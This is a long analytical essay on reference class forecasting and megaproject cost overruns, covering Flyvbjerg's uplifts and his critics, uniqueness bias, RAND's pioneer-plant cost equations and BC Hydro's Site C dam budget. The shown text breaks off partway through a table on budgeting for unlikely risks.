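These details of the design come from a review of 61 papers that Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, published in 2025. Its authors are unusually well placed to be fair. Chantal Cantarelli, who led the Dutch study of cost overruns, has worked with Flyvbjerg, while Jeffrey Pinto has written with his critics. They judge the evidence generally positive, with several exceptions:

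- For public buildings in Turkey, with 420 completed projects, the method gave the best forecasts before design. After design, simple regression did better.
- For 110 Icelandic transport projects, the researcher saw no urgent need for it, since the road administration's estimates were already fairly accurate.
- For the decommissioning of nine American nuclear plants, traditional methods could do better at moderate levels of confidence, and reference class forecasting tended to do better when the aim was to guard against high costs.
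- For 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank had financed, using the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, and would not have improved the economic results overall.

The hydropower result is more about investment decisions than forecast accuracy. A P80 budget is deliberately set above the most likely cost, so an investor who rejects every project that looks unprofitable at P80 will reject some that would have been profitable.

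The most critical study, Themsen's *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (2019), follows one project, the replacement of every signalling system on Denmark's national railway. The Danish Parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner for it in January 2009, on a budget prepared with reference class forecasting. By about 2017 the managers expected to spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than they had promised. Themsen argues that everyone who helps to make an estimate shapes it, so a technique that claims to remove bias is bound to fail.

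The case reflects very badly on the method, but it cannot support that general conclusion. A reserve is meant to be spent when things go badly, and even a sound P80 budget will be too small one time in five. The delay and the reduced scope are worse signs, because a project that meets its budget by delivering less has not met its forecast. But Themsen had no second signalling programme budgeted in the ordinary way, so there is no comparison to show whether planners without the method would have done better. The choice of reference class may also have contributed to the problems, because replacing a whole country's signals has a lot in common with a large IT project, and the record of building railway lines may be a poor guide to it.

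### What counts as similar

In the British scheme, a project's budget can depend heavily on the class it is put in. Flyvbjerg and Cowi put guided buses that run on wheels with the roads and guided buses that run on tracks with the railways. A £100 million guided busway would therefore need £132 million at P80 if classed as a road and £157 million if classed as a railway.

Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, studied which similarities between projects matter. They asked 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy what makes two projects alike, then used the six best answers to divide 52 real projects into classes. Matching on one property brought cost forecasts 1.1 percentage points closer to the outcome than the original estimates. The gain was 3.8 points with five properties and 3.2 with six. The gains for time were larger, reaching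 6.9 points with five properties.

These are preliminary results from a small sample. Even if each property had only two levels, five properties would make 32 possible classes, with fewer than two projects per class on average. Narrow classes may have helped, but choosing the best number of properties after seeing the results makes the gain look more certain than it is. The researchers also tried allowing for the spread of past errors, which adds a margin for bad luck. Such a margin is useful in a budget but makes a best guess less accurate. The cost forecasts became about four points worse on average, and the researchers suspect that the adjustment overcorrected the estimates.

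*Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"*, a May 2026 post on a project management site, describes a more systematic experiment on American mass transit. Instead of using labels such as "light rail" and "metro", its author had a clustering algorithm group projects by track length, number of stations, share of the line underground and rolling stock. The algorithm did not use cost or schedule results, so it could not simply put the expensive failures together. Each new grouping changed the distribution of overruns, and therefore the uplifts and contingency a project would need. The author gives no figures for the size of these changes and does not report whether the clusters predicted final costs better than the usual labels. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of class matters for American transit but gives no reason to prefer the clusters. The author recommends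 that forecasters justify their class, try some alternatives and publish how much the forecast changes, which is sound advice whether or not the clusters predict better.

We don't yet know how much the choice of reference class changes a forecast in ordinary use. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest giving several managers the same historical data and comparing the classes they choose, which would be cheap. If the managers' P80 figures differed by 30%, reporting only one of them would make the forecast seem far more certain than it is.

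Officials have since tried to match new projects more closely to past ones by stage. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* added more past projects and extended the classes to the two earlier stages of a business case. Arup had no figures for those stages in 2004 and had to use uplifts meant for a later one.

### The dispute over baselines, sampling and causes

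Flyvbjerg's critics question both the method and the data behind the uplifts. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked his work in 2018 in language unusual for an engineering journal, using the word "myths" fifteen times and the phrase "fake news". Flyvbjerg and thirteen other researchers who had worked on his data and methods replied.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui favour the contract budget as the baseline and think that an earlier one inflates overruns. A paper in *Construction Research Congress 2020* (2020) reports on 83 American rail transit projects, which cost 32.4% more on average than the estimates made when planners were choosing between alternatives, but only 7.3% more than the estimates in the later federal funding agreements. For an uplift, the baseline only has to match the estimate that the forecaster wants to correct. On these averages, the uplift would be about 32% for an early planning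 estimate and about 7% for one from a funding agreement.

The critics objected that Flyvbjerg's original 258 transport projects did not represent all such projects and that he should have had 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that they had used every project with reliable data, had said from the start that the sample was probably unrepresentative, and had given reasons to think that the true overruns were larger. They added that a sample is big enough if its results are statistically significant. They are right that 383 is not a required minimum, but significance only shows that the average overrun is unlikely to be zero. An uplift depends on the upper part of the distribution, which needs more data to estimate. With 172 roads, the standard error on the 80% behind the P80 figure is about three percentage points, even if the roads were a random sample. With 40 roads, it would be more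 than six. Adding cases also would not correct the bias in a sample that is missing the worst projects.

The two sides disagree most about what causes overruns. Flyvbjerg attributes them mainly to bias, meaning both honest optimism and deliberate understatement by promoters seeking approval. Love and colleagues put more weight on complexity, uncertainty and changes to a project's scope, and they point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. They also doubt that experiments on individuals apply to teams, whose members may correct one another's errors. Flyvbjerg replies that honest errors should average near zero and shrink as data and models improve, whereas overruns average well above zero and forecasts did not improve in 70 years.

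The second part of that reply looks weaker now, because early estimates for the American rail projects became significantly more accurate over four decades. The first part is better supported. Costs can double more easily than they can halve, so honest errors might push the average overrun above zero, but they would still leave about half of all projects at or under the estimate. In Flyvbjerg's rail class, half overran by more than 40%, so the estimates were systematically low. We can't tell from the overruns alone whether the cause was optimism, dishonesty or politicians who kept adding stations. In a later paper, Ika, Love and Pinto accept that both bias and error contribute.

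A forecaster who stays within a class can often ignore whether past overruns came from scope changes or underestimates. If railways reliably gain stations after approval, the next railway probably will too, and the uplift covers the added cost. The distinction matters if conditions change. A government that forbids additions after approval may need a smaller uplift, but it cannot calculate how much smaller from past overruns that mix the two causes. Cantarelli and colleagues make a similar complaint about reducing an uplift for risks that managers have dealt with, since nobody has worked out how much a given precaution should lower it.

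The critics also have a good point that promoters have an incentive to offset the uplift. A promoter who wants £320 million approved and knows that officials will add 57% can submit an estimate of £204 million. The resulting overrun would eventually enter the reference class and raise later uplifts, and later promoters could then lower their estimates further. Flyvbjerg himself thinks the method has little potential where promoters understate costs on purpose, unless independent reviewers check their work and promoters are penalized for bad forecasts.

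### Projects outside the original classes

None of these tests measures how well data from one class of project predict outcomes in another. The Turkish and nuclear studies applied the procedure to new types of project, but they used data from those types. They show that the procedure can work for other types of project once some of that type have been finished. The Danish signalling programme comes closer to a test of an unfamiliar project, but it is a single case.

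The British uplifts allow a rough test of using one project type to forecast another. Suppose an analyst in 2004 had records of 172 roads but no railways, and used them to set a railway budget at P80, meaning it should have an 80% chance of being enough. The uplift would have been 32%. More than half of the railways in Flyvbjerg's data overran by more than that, so the budget would have had less than a 50% chance of being enough. For bridges and tunnels, the same uplift would have been too small somewhere between 20% and 50% of the time. The analyst could not have discovered this from road data, even with records of more roads.

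The same figures give a first estimate of t. On the logarithmic scale of the two-level model, the midpoints for roads, bridges and tunnels, and rail are 0.14, 0.21 and 0.34. Their standard deviation is 0.10, so t is about 0.14 when one of these types is used to forecast another. This estimate rests on only three types, all of them transport. In a comparison of 25 project types that Cantarelli and colleagues cite, average overruns range from 1% to 238%. If those averages roughly follow a normal curve on the logarithmic scale, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.3 and a t above 0.4, although one extreme type could account for much of the range.

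Some planners now use the method even when the right class has no members. No one has yet built a fusion power plant, so the planners of STEP, Britain's programme to build a prototype, assemble a mixed class from nuclear fission, space missions, major transport projects and scientific facilities such as CERN, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026). Using several types is more sensible than relying on one, since it shows roughly how much types differ. But the planners choose the mixture, and a larger share of space missions or a smaller share of transport projects would produce a different budget. They cannot check their choice against the actual cost of a fusion plant until someone finishes one.

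## New technology and the claim that a project is unique

Planners of a fusion power plant can fairly say that nobody has built one before. Managers often make similar claims about ordinary projects to explain why other people's overruns aren't relevant to theirs. Researchers have found that managers exaggerate how unusual their projects are, but also that estimates are less accurate when a project does depend on new technology. Forecasters therefore need a way to distinguish new technology from a manager's feeling that the project is special.

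### Uniqueness bias

Uniqueness bias is the tendency of planners and managers to see their project as more unusual than it is. Psychologists first used the term for people who think their health, intelligence or looks are more exceptional than they are. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, applied it to projects and suggested that non-standard technology and designs encourage it. The profession also encourages it, because the Project Management Institute, the largest professional body in the field, includes uniqueness in its definition of a project, as its British counterpart did until 2019. Some managers also have a motive to exaggerate, because an idea that looks new attracts funding more easily than a copy.

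Many projects are new only to the people doing them. California had never built a high-speed railway when it started on a line between Los Angeles and San Francisco, but other places had built dozens. Flyvbjerg (2021) uses this example in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* and argues that people mistake local novelty for global novelty because local experience comes to mind first. He also cites research on IT projects, including a 2013 paper he wrote with Alexander Budzier, that found managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers.

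Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed results in *Uniqueness Bias*. They contacted 365 organisations, found 34 with usable records of estimates and outcomes, and interviewed the leaders of 219 completed IT projects costing between $77,000 and $4.5 billion. The projects finished between 2005 and 2014, so some may also be in the 2013 paper, and the two results may not be independent.

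Each leader rated, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that "This project is unique, and therefore it is difficult to compare with other projects." Among the 167 projects with cost data, each additional point was associated with 4.9 more percentage points of cost overrun (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.7). On the fitted line, a project rated 1 would finish about 6% under budget and a project rated 10 about 38% over. That gap of roughly 45 points is large but imprecisely estimated, with a confidence interval of about 10 to 78 points. *The Uniqueness Trap*, a 2025 article on the same data, reports that 37% of the projects rated 10 exceeded their budgets by more than 75%.

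Ratings had no significant relationship with delays in 108 projects or with benefit shortfalls in 38. The sample for benefits is too small to show much, but the result for delays is harder to explain. If managers plan badly because they think they have nothing to learn from others, they should misjudge their timetables as well as their budgets.

### Belief or difficulty

Managers who call a project unique might do worse because of that belief, or because their projects are harder. Flyvbjerg and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because of what they found when they searched 6,219 other projects for ones similar to the 59 rated 7 or higher. In every case, the same organisation or another in its industry had already done something similar. Five of the 59, for example, were projects to bring banks into line with new regulations. Each bank had completed such work before, and its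 competitors were dealing with the same type of regulation at the same time.

This is good evidence that the managers were wrong to call their projects unique. It is weaker evidence about how difficult the projects were, because a project can be much harder than its predecessor. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also conclude that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated. But if every project has a predecessor, actual uniqueness does not vary, so its correlation with perceived uniqueness cannot be calculated. A useful test would measure how much each project differed from its nearest predecessor.

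Managers gave higher ratings to projects that were complex, politically sensitive, full of unknowns or subject to shifting requirements, but none of these features alone had a significant effect on overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues took this as a second reason to conclude that the belief caused the overruns. That doesn't follow, because with 167 projects and four overlapping features, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. The rating might also be a better summary of a project's difficulty than any one feature, in which case it would predict overruns even if the belief did no harm.

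Another problem is that the researchers asked for the ratings in interviews held after the projects had finished. A manager whose project had gone 80% over budget has an obvious reason to remember it as unlike any other, so some of the correlation may exist because overruns influenced the ratings.

Inexperience could also produce it. At a global logistics company in the study, the chief information officer was surprised that one project had scored 10. The project was to install a standard warehouse package that the company had already installed in nearly 1,000 other locations. When he telephoned the manager, she or he said it was unique because nobody had used the software in the Czech Republic before. This illustrates uniqueness bias, but the manager may also have been doing the job for the first time, and newcomers can overspend whatever they believe about their projects.

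The belief that a project is unique probably does some harm, because a manager who never looks for comparable projects cannot learn from them. No one knows how much of the 45 points it explains. To find out, researchers could collect the ratings before work starts, have outsiders score the technical difficulty, and ask a randomly chosen half of the managers to find three comparable projects before they set a budget. If the belief increases overruns, that half should have smaller ones.

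A forecaster can use a high rating as a warning without knowing its cause, but should be careful about the size of the effect, because all the projects were in IT. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, found that IT carries more cost risk than any of 22 other project types. The cause matters a great deal to someone trying to prevent an overrun, because a few telephone calls may correct a mistaken belief that a project is unique, but a hard project needs a larger budget or a simpler design.

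Even if a manager is right that a project is unique, the claim cannot support a confident estimate, because it removes the evidence that would justify a narrow range of outcomes. A manager who sets aside other people's overruns on these grounds but budgets a 10% contingency is being inconsistent, since a reserve that small is suited to a routine project.

### The RAND study of pioneer plants

The evidence that new technology makes cost estimates less accurate is older and uses a better measure of newness. In the late 1970s the US Department of Energy asked the research organisation RAND to investigate why cost estimates for synthetic fuel plants kept rising. Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979), in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, found that the same factors led to estimating errors in every type of system they examined: how well planners had defined the system when they made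 the estimate, later changes to it, and how much technological innovation it required.

Until then, researchers had isolated such factors statistically only for weapons. In a 1965 RAND study, Robert Summers had explained much of the variation in the accuracy of weapon cost estimates by how much technical advance a programme required, how long its development took, and how early in development the estimate was made. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, applied the approach to chemical, oil and minerals plants. They could not use project length, as Summers had, because nobody knows it until the project is over.

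Thirty-four companies gave Merrow and colleagues confidential data on 44 plants built in the United States and Canada over the previous fifteen years. Most were pioneers, meaning that they used some technology for the first time on a commercial scale, and a few were standard plants for comparison. The cost analysis used 106 estimates for 40 of the plants. Merrow and colleagues first removed the effects of unexpected inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and decisions to change a plant's capacity or products. They then divided each estimate by the actual cost in constant dollars, so a ratio of 1 means the estimate was exact and 0.5 means the plant cost twice as much as estimated.

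The earliest estimates averaged 49% of the actual cost, although engineers had expected them to fall within about 40% of it in either direction. Estimates from the end of project definition, when companies decide whether to pay for a full design, averaged 78%, and those made with the engineering nearly complete averaged 93%. All the external factors together accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall, although companies tended to blame inflation, regulators and bad luck.

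Six measures explained most of the variation in what remained:

estimate ÷ actual cost = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137C + 0.00111D − kP

- N is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology unproven in commercial use.
- I is a score from 0 to 5 for how much trouble engineers had with impurities during development.
- C is the number of linked process steps in the plant.
- D is the percentage of three easily forgotten items, such as land and initial stocks, that the estimate includes.
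- P is a score for project definition, from 2 when the engineering and site studies are complete to 8 when nobody has started them.
- k is 0.04011 if the process has at least reached large-scale demonstration, and 0.06361 if it is still in research and development.

The sixth measure is the process's stage of development, which determines k. The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratio, with a standard error of 0.083.

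Technology maturity, meaning how far a technology has come from the laboratory towards routine use, enters the equation twice. Companies placed each process on a four-stage scale, from laboratory experiments to completed development, and Merrow and colleagues split the scale in the middle to set k. For N they used a stricter standard, counting a technology as proven only if it was already in commercial use, so a successful pilot plant was not enough. They found no link between pilot plants and better estimates, although missing data weakened the test.

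New technology raises costs because it brings unforeseen problems. Engineers can budget for the difficulties they expect, but others appear only during detailed design or start-up. Fixing these almost always adds to the cost. The plant might need an extra unit to remove impurities, a more expensive alloy, or additional storage to keep it running during breakdowns. Estimates made before these problems appear don't include the cost of fixing them.

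### One plant with little or much new technology

Suppose engineers estimate a plant at $100 million. Its process has reached commercial scale, and everything apart from its share of new technology matches the average in the RAND data: 2.3 for impurities, 5.7 steps, 35.8% for the forgotten items and 3.8 for project definition. If unproven technology makes up 10% of the estimate, the equation gives

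1.122 − 0.030 − 0.049 − 0.065 + 0.040 − 0.152 = 0.866

and the expected cost is $100 million ÷ 0.866, or $115 million. If unproven technology makes up 60%, the second term becomes −0.178, the ratio falls to 0.717 and the expected cost rises to $139 million. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an estimate made while the process is still in research and development, with a project definition score of 7.

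| Share of estimate in unproven technology | Expected cost, process proven and average definition | Expected cost, process in R&D and little definition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $115 million | $175 million |
| 30% | $124 million | $195 million |
| 60% | $139 million | $236 million |

New technology makes both early and later estimates less accurate, but an early estimate for a mostly familiar plant is less accurate than a later estimate for a very innovative one. People blame novelty for some errors that come from estimating before they know what they will build. Pioneer projects tend to have both problems, because their promoters need an estimate to justify doing the design work.

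The equation also gives a range. If its errors follow a normal curve, the P80 for the better-defined plant is $126 million with 10% new technology and $154 million with 60%. A company that used the same 26% allowance for both would have about an 18% chance of staying within budget on the plant with 60% new technology.

These ranges are almost certainly too narrow. All 106 predictions came within 17 percentage points of the actual ratio, but Merrow and colleagues tested the equation on the same estimates they had used to build it. They had more than 400 items of data on each plant and tried many combinations of variables before choosing the ones in the equation. Several estimates often came from one plant, so the sample contains less information than the same number of independent estimates would. Confidentiality agreements also kept them from publishing data that might identify a plant, which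 makes the work hard for outsiders to check.

The impurity scores have the same weakness as the uniqueness ratings, since company engineers assigned them after the plants were built, when they already knew how the projects had turned out. Hindsight is less likely to affect the share of cost in new technology, because that depends on which equipment was new and how much the estimate allowed for it.

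Merrow and colleagues advised companies to fit a similar equation to their own projects rather than rely on the exact coefficients. They still thought the original equation was a better guide than a conventional estimate, and RAND soon published instructions for using it in Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (1983). Merrow and colleagues left out estimates that managers had ordered staff to reduce. These were even further below the actual cost than the estimates they replaced, so the equation will be too optimistic where managers do this.

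### Pioneers as a reference class

Merrow and colleagues asked why companies kept underestimating pioneer plants after years of bad experience. One reason was that most of a company's plants are standard, and conventional methods estimate those reasonably well. The company's overall record therefore looks much better than its record on pioneer plants, and managers who apply the overall record to a pioneer plant will be too confident. Many companies also kept poor records or never analysed the ones they had.

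Another reason was that managers blamed each failure on special circumstances, identifying the immediate cause and concluding that it would not happen again. Merrow and colleagues thought the managers were usually right about the specific cause, but that something very similar probably would happen. This is uniqueness bias about past projects, and it removes from the record the cases that planners of a pioneer project need.

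The RAND plants made different products by different processes, and most included something that nobody had done commercially before, but their estimates went wrong in similar enough ways that one equation could fit them. A planner who has no earlier examples of a new technology can therefore still consult the record of other first attempts. That record shows that first attempts tend to cost more than planned, so in the two-level model it helps with the centre of the forecast as well as the between-type variance. An equation from chemical plants might still be a fair guide to a hydrogen plant but a poor one to a software system.

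A measure such as the share of unproven technology can also help officials decide where a project belongs in a wide range of uplifts, like the British range for IT systems. Without some measure of newness, a promoter can always argue for the low end.

According to Flyvbjerg, NASA's leaders rejected the idea that the Apollo programme was unique, because the basic knowledge and technology for landing people on the moon already existed. But they also criticised their cost engineers for assuming that everything would work. The engineers raised their estimate from $10 billion to $13 billion. To allow for the unknown, the leaders then raised it by 54%, to $20 billion, and Congress approved that figure. Flyvbjerg considers this increase the main reason why Apollo finished on budget. Apollo is a single case that people remember because it went well, so it can't show that 54% was the right margin.

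In 2004, a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear power stations. Flyvbjerg at first told him he could not help, because he had no data on decommissioning and no other country had carried out such a programme. The official suggested using the cost overruns on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum. Nuclear companies would start paying into a fund on that basis, and the government would raise the payments as it learned more. Flyvbjerg and colleagues present this as a lesson in avoiding the uniqueness trap. The official still had to assume that decommissioning was at least as risky as transport projects, but he could correct the payments for decades if he was wrong. Someone who approves a dam using a minimum estimate has much less room for correction, because most of the money is committed once construction is under way.

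Analogies are less reliable when people choose them after the event. At a conference for IT leaders, one participant called mobile text messaging a unique project because nobody had foreseen how popular it would become. Others replied that the telegraph, telephone, radio and fax machine had all started slowly before their use took off, and that the inventors of texting could have expected the same. But all of those technologies succeeded, and a forecaster in the early days of texting would also have needed the record of communication technologies that started slowly and then disappeared.

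### Familiar and unfamiliar parts

If no past project is similar enough, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend breaking the new one into parts and looking for a record of each part. A project leader at an international bank told them that many of his colleagues had considered their IT programmes unique until they divided them into tasks. A team moving data to a new system could then ask others who had done so, and a team that needed a test environment could find out how long earlier ones took to set up.

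To forecast this way, a planner lists the project's parts and checks who has built each one before, at what scale, and whether it has been in normal commercial use. The planner bases the forecast for each part on its record, if it has a good one. For the other parts, the planner uses a wider range and a higher central estimate, based where possible on other first attempts. The planner then has to combine these forecasts into a total, which is the hardest step.

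The familiar parts may add very little to the uncertainty of the total cost. Suppose the utility's $8 billion project includes $1 billion for substations and power lines, with a standard deviation of 10%, and $7 billion for the dam, with a standard deviation of 36%. If the two costs vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of about $2.5 billion. Predicting the cost of the substations and lines perfectly would reduce that by only about $2 million. Breaking the project into parts is still worthwhile, because it shows the board how little of the risk the utility's record covers.

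A part's share of the cost is also a poor guide to whether the finished project will work. Merrow and colleagues made a second equation for output, which they measured as a percentage of the plant's design capacity in months 7 to 12 after start-up:

output = 85.8 − 9.69S + 0.33B − 4.12W − 17.9 if the plant mainly processes solids

Here S is the number of new process steps, and W is a score from 0 to 5 for problems with waste during development. B is the percentage of the heat and material balance equations that come from data on earlier plants and not from theory. These balances describe how much energy and material flows through each step, and engineers use them to size the equipment. The equation explains 90% of the variation among 43 plants, with a standard error of 9.3 percentage points, though Merrow and colleagues again tested it on the plants they had used to build it.

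The share of a plant's cost that went to new technology was the best predictor of errors in cost estimates, but the number of new steps predicted output better. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of design capacity, while the others averaged 66%. A cheap step can stop a plant as easily as an expensive one, so a new step that makes up 2% of the budget may matter little to the cost forecast but a great deal to the forecast of whether the plant will run.

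The position of a new part can also matter. Merrow and colleagues suspected that the balance equations were such a strong predictor because they reflect where the new steps are. A plant that processes liquids might have ten steps, one of them new, and a waste score of 2. If the new step comes last, engineers might have data from earlier plants for 90% of the balances, and the equation gives an expected output of 98%. If the new step comes first, its products flow through all the others, so engineers might have data for only 10% of the balances. The expected output is then 71%, although the other nine steps are equally familiar in both cases.

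This is one way a part's record can stop justifying forecasts about it. The record shows how the part behaved with the inputs it used to receive, and a new adjacent part can change those inputs.

Merrow and colleagues counted the new connections between proven steps in each of 43 plants and, to their surprise, found no significant relationship between that count and cost error or output. The correlation was close to zero for cost and −0.29 for output, just short of their significance threshold, and the count added nothing to the analysis of output once they had taken other factors into account. With 43 plants, they could have missed a moderate effect. The result may also depend on the industry, because chemical engineers can often measure what flows out of one step and design the next to receive it. When the equations for these flows are known, a new connection may bring few surprises. Software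 and organisations seldom have equivalent equations.

Connections between parts also affect the total cost, but this effect can't be estimated from the parts' separate records, which could be identical whether or not the costs are correlated. Suppose a project has ten parts, each with an estimate of $100 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. If their costs vary independently, good and bad results largely cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of $63 million and a P80 of $1.05 billion. If every pair of parts has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to $148 million and the P80 to $1.12 billion.

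To estimate the correlation, a planner needs records of whole projects in which similar parts were built together, because records from ten unrelated projects do not show it, however long they are. If no such projects exist, the planner can look for shared causes, such as one contractor, one site or one late design on which everything else depends. Adding up the P80s of the separate parts gives $1.17 billion, which is the right P80 for the whole project only if all ten parts go well or badly together. This total is a sensible upper figure when nobody knows the correlation, but it leaves out any work missing from the separate estimates, such as the software that connects the parts.

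A builder can also reduce the number of unfamiliar parts. Merrow and colleagues found that companies often introduced several new steps in one plant when they could have introduced each separately. The plants that ran below 40% of capacity had at least four new steps, and engineers had no data from earlier plants for most of the balances. Some technologies work only if all their new parts are introduced together. For those, Merrow and colleagues thought a company should probably base its decision on the technology's long-term prospects rather than the expected returns from the first plant.

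## Larger projects: BC Hydro's record and the Site C dam

BC Hydro's Site C dam, on the Peace River in northeastern British Columbia, used little new technology. It is an earthfill dam with six turbines, the third dam on the river, but it was much larger than the utility's other recent projects. In December 2014 the provincial government approved a budget of C$8.775 billion. By February 2021 it had raised the budget to C$16 billion.

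### The record in 2013

The year before the approval, BC Hydro's chief executive, Charles Reid, defended the utility's construction spending in its *Message from the CEO*. He claimed a "strong track record" and wrote that the vast majority of projects finished on time and on budget. Three recent projects had together finished nearly $90 million under budget: a turbine at the Revelstoke dam, spillway gates at the Stave Falls dam, and a transmission line in the Columbia Valley. Most of the large projects then under construction, worth nearly $4 billion, were tracking at or under budget.

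Reid admitted one large miss, the Northwest Transmission Line, which was going to cost $736 million. He said BC Hydro had underestimated the project's challenges. The line's overrun was larger than the three successful projects' combined savings unless its original budget was above $646 million.

Reid did not mention Site C. He also did not say how many projects he was counting or which budgets he was measuring against, so readers could not tell from his message how often BC Hydro met its estimates. The $4 billion of unfinished work was still a forecast. He fairly pointed out that a utility could always finish below forecast by padding its estimates, and that this would be poor management.

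The projects he listed were turbines, spillway gates, power lines, smart meters and upgrades to old dams. BC Hydro's *Lessons Learned Report to Inform Future Major Capital Projects* (2025) lists nine other major projects of similar kinds, four in transmission and five upgrades or replacements at existing generating sites. BC Hydro had built big dams from the 1960s to the 1980s, so it had more relevant experience than a utility that had built only substations. But few of the people who priced and built those dams could still have been working there in 2014.

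Site C was also far bigger than anything on either list. BC Hydro classes a project as large if it costs more than $150 million, and the original Site C budget was 58 times that. That budget was 12 times the cost of the Northwest Transmission Line and more than twice the combined value of all the large projects that Reid said were under construction.

### How BC Hydro set the 2014 budget

The British Columbia Utilities Commission, which regulates BC Hydro, later asked how the utility had arrived at its figures. According to BC Hydro's *Responses to BCUC Staff Information Request No. 1* (2026), estimators priced the work from a preliminary design, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation using a best and a worst case for each line of the estimate. The result set the contingency, which was for risks the project team could reasonably control. A separate reserve, held by the province's Treasury Board,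 was for risks outside the team's control, such as higher interest rates, higher inflation or a delay to critical work.

| $ million | 2014 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost before contingency | 7,543 | 9,134 | 15,263 |
| Contingency | 792 | 858 | 737 |
| Reserve | 440 | 708 | 0 |
| Total budget | 8,775 | 10,700 | 16,000 |

(Another of BC Hydro's filings puts the 2014 contingency at $794 million.)

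The professional association whose standards BC Hydro follows no longer recommends setting contingency from ranges on individual line items. One weakness is that the ranges cover errors in pricing the work estimators have listed, but not work that nobody yet knows is necessary, such as strengthening a foundation.

Three outside reviews supported the estimate in 2014. The accounting firm KPMG concluded that the team had assessed its risks diligently, and it thought a reserve of at least 5% of direct costs would be reasonable. The risk consultancy Marsh praised the risk planning. A panel of four contractors, with 35 to 50 years of experience, judged the estimate accurate enough for a final decision and the allowances sufficient to cover any reasonable increase. The panel also saw some opportunities to cut costs.

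In the passages BC Hydro quotes, the reviewers assess how carefully the team built its estimate, but none compares the total with how other dams turned out. KPMG drew on its experience of other projects when it suggested a reserve, but the reviews otherwise checked the inside view. Because all three reviews assessed the same estimate, their favourable findings are weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be.

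BC Hydro's record supported the estimate only indirectly. The utility prepared Site C's budget with its usual estimating process and to its usual standard, under which the final cost was expected to fall between 10% below the budget and 15% above it, or $7.9 billion to $10.1 billion. If the process had produced good estimates for turbines and power lines, that was some reason to trust it again, provided it worked equally well on a dam.

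### What raised the cost

In February 2017 a crack opened in the left bank of the river during excavation for a construction road, and a second, smaller one appeared in May. BC Hydro had known that the slope contained ancient slides and weak layers, but the layers extended further than it had thought, and engineers had to redesign the slope. The project then missed its chance to divert the river in 2019. Crews could divert it only during a few weeks each autumn, so they had to wait a full year.

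That same year, a new provincial government asked the regulator to examine the consequences of completing, suspending or abandoning the dam. The regulator reported in November 2017 that it was not persuaded BC Hydro would finish within budget and that the cost might exceed $10 billion. This was a better warning than any in the 2014 reviews, although the regulator had two years of construction to examine. The government decided to continue, and in February 2018 it raised the budget to $10.7 billion.

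In late 2018 instruments detected small movements in a weak layer of rock under the right bank, beneath the concrete that would support the powerhouse and spillways. Engineers eventually anchored the structures with 96 piles, each up to two metres across, and improved the lining and drainage of the channel that brings in water. The project also lost about 60% of its 2020 summer construction season to the pandemic, which delayed completion by a year. The next table divides the two budget increases by cause, using BC Hydro's figures.

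| $ billion | Added in 2018 | Added in 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bank cracks and river diversion delay | 0.61 | – | 0.61 |
| Right bank foundations | – | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Pandemic | – | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Everything else, net | 1.32 | 2.55 | 3.87 |
| Total | 1.93 | 5.30 | 7.23 |

BC Hydro attributes the increases largely to unlikely events, but the two ground problems and the pandemic account for less than half of the total. The rest came from more ordinary causes. Bids for the generating station and spillways were higher than expected. Contractors made claims for delays and changes. Designers revised the highways, transmission towers and ventilation systems. BC Hydro also needed about $1 billion more for its own engineers and managers.

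Without the three events, the 2021 budget would have been about $12.6 billion, 44% above the 2014 figure. This estimate is rough, because delays on one part of the site led to claims on others, so some of the ordinary costs probably resulted from the unusual events. Even so, the original contingency and reserve would have been far too small.

The 2018 budget is a useful second test, because by then BC Hydro had two and a half years of experience with the project. It based the new reserve largely on the possibility that river diversion would be a year late. Crews diverted the river on the revised schedule, in October 2020, but the budget still rose by another 50%.

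BC Hydro had spent $14.5 billion by June 2025. All six turbines were running by August, and the utility expects to finish the remaining work by March 2027 within the $16 billion budget. If it spends all of it, the overrun will be 82%. Interest during construction accounts for only about $0.6 billion of the increase.

### Budgeting for unlikely events

According to BC Hydro's *Site C Lessons Learned Report Executive Summary* (2025), planners knew that the ground on either bank might cause problems, but they rated the chance as low because engineers had been investigating the site since 1975. Following industry practice, they left the full cost of such events out of the budget. The contingency and reserve in 2014 totaled about $1.2 billion, while the two ground problems and the pandemic cost nearly $3.4 billion.

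One reason for this practice is that a budget that includes the full cost of a problem with a 5% chance of happening will be too large 95% of the time. A public utility that set aside $3 billion for problems that never happened would tie up money and might be tempted to spend it. BC Hydro argues that enlarging reserves for such events, or completing more of the design before approval, would probably be "speculative, cost prohibitive, and against accepted cost estimating best practices".

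The argument is reasonable for one unlikely event but much weaker for many. Suppose the ordinary uncertainties on a project give its cost a standard deviation of $500 million, and the project also faces independent risks that each have a 5% chance of adding $2 billion.

| Number of such risks | Chance that at least one occurs | P50 above the base cost | P90 above the base cost |
|---|---|---|---|
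| 0 | 0% | $0 | $0.6 billion |
| 1 | 5% | $0.03 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 10 | 40% | $0.5 billion | $2.8 billion |

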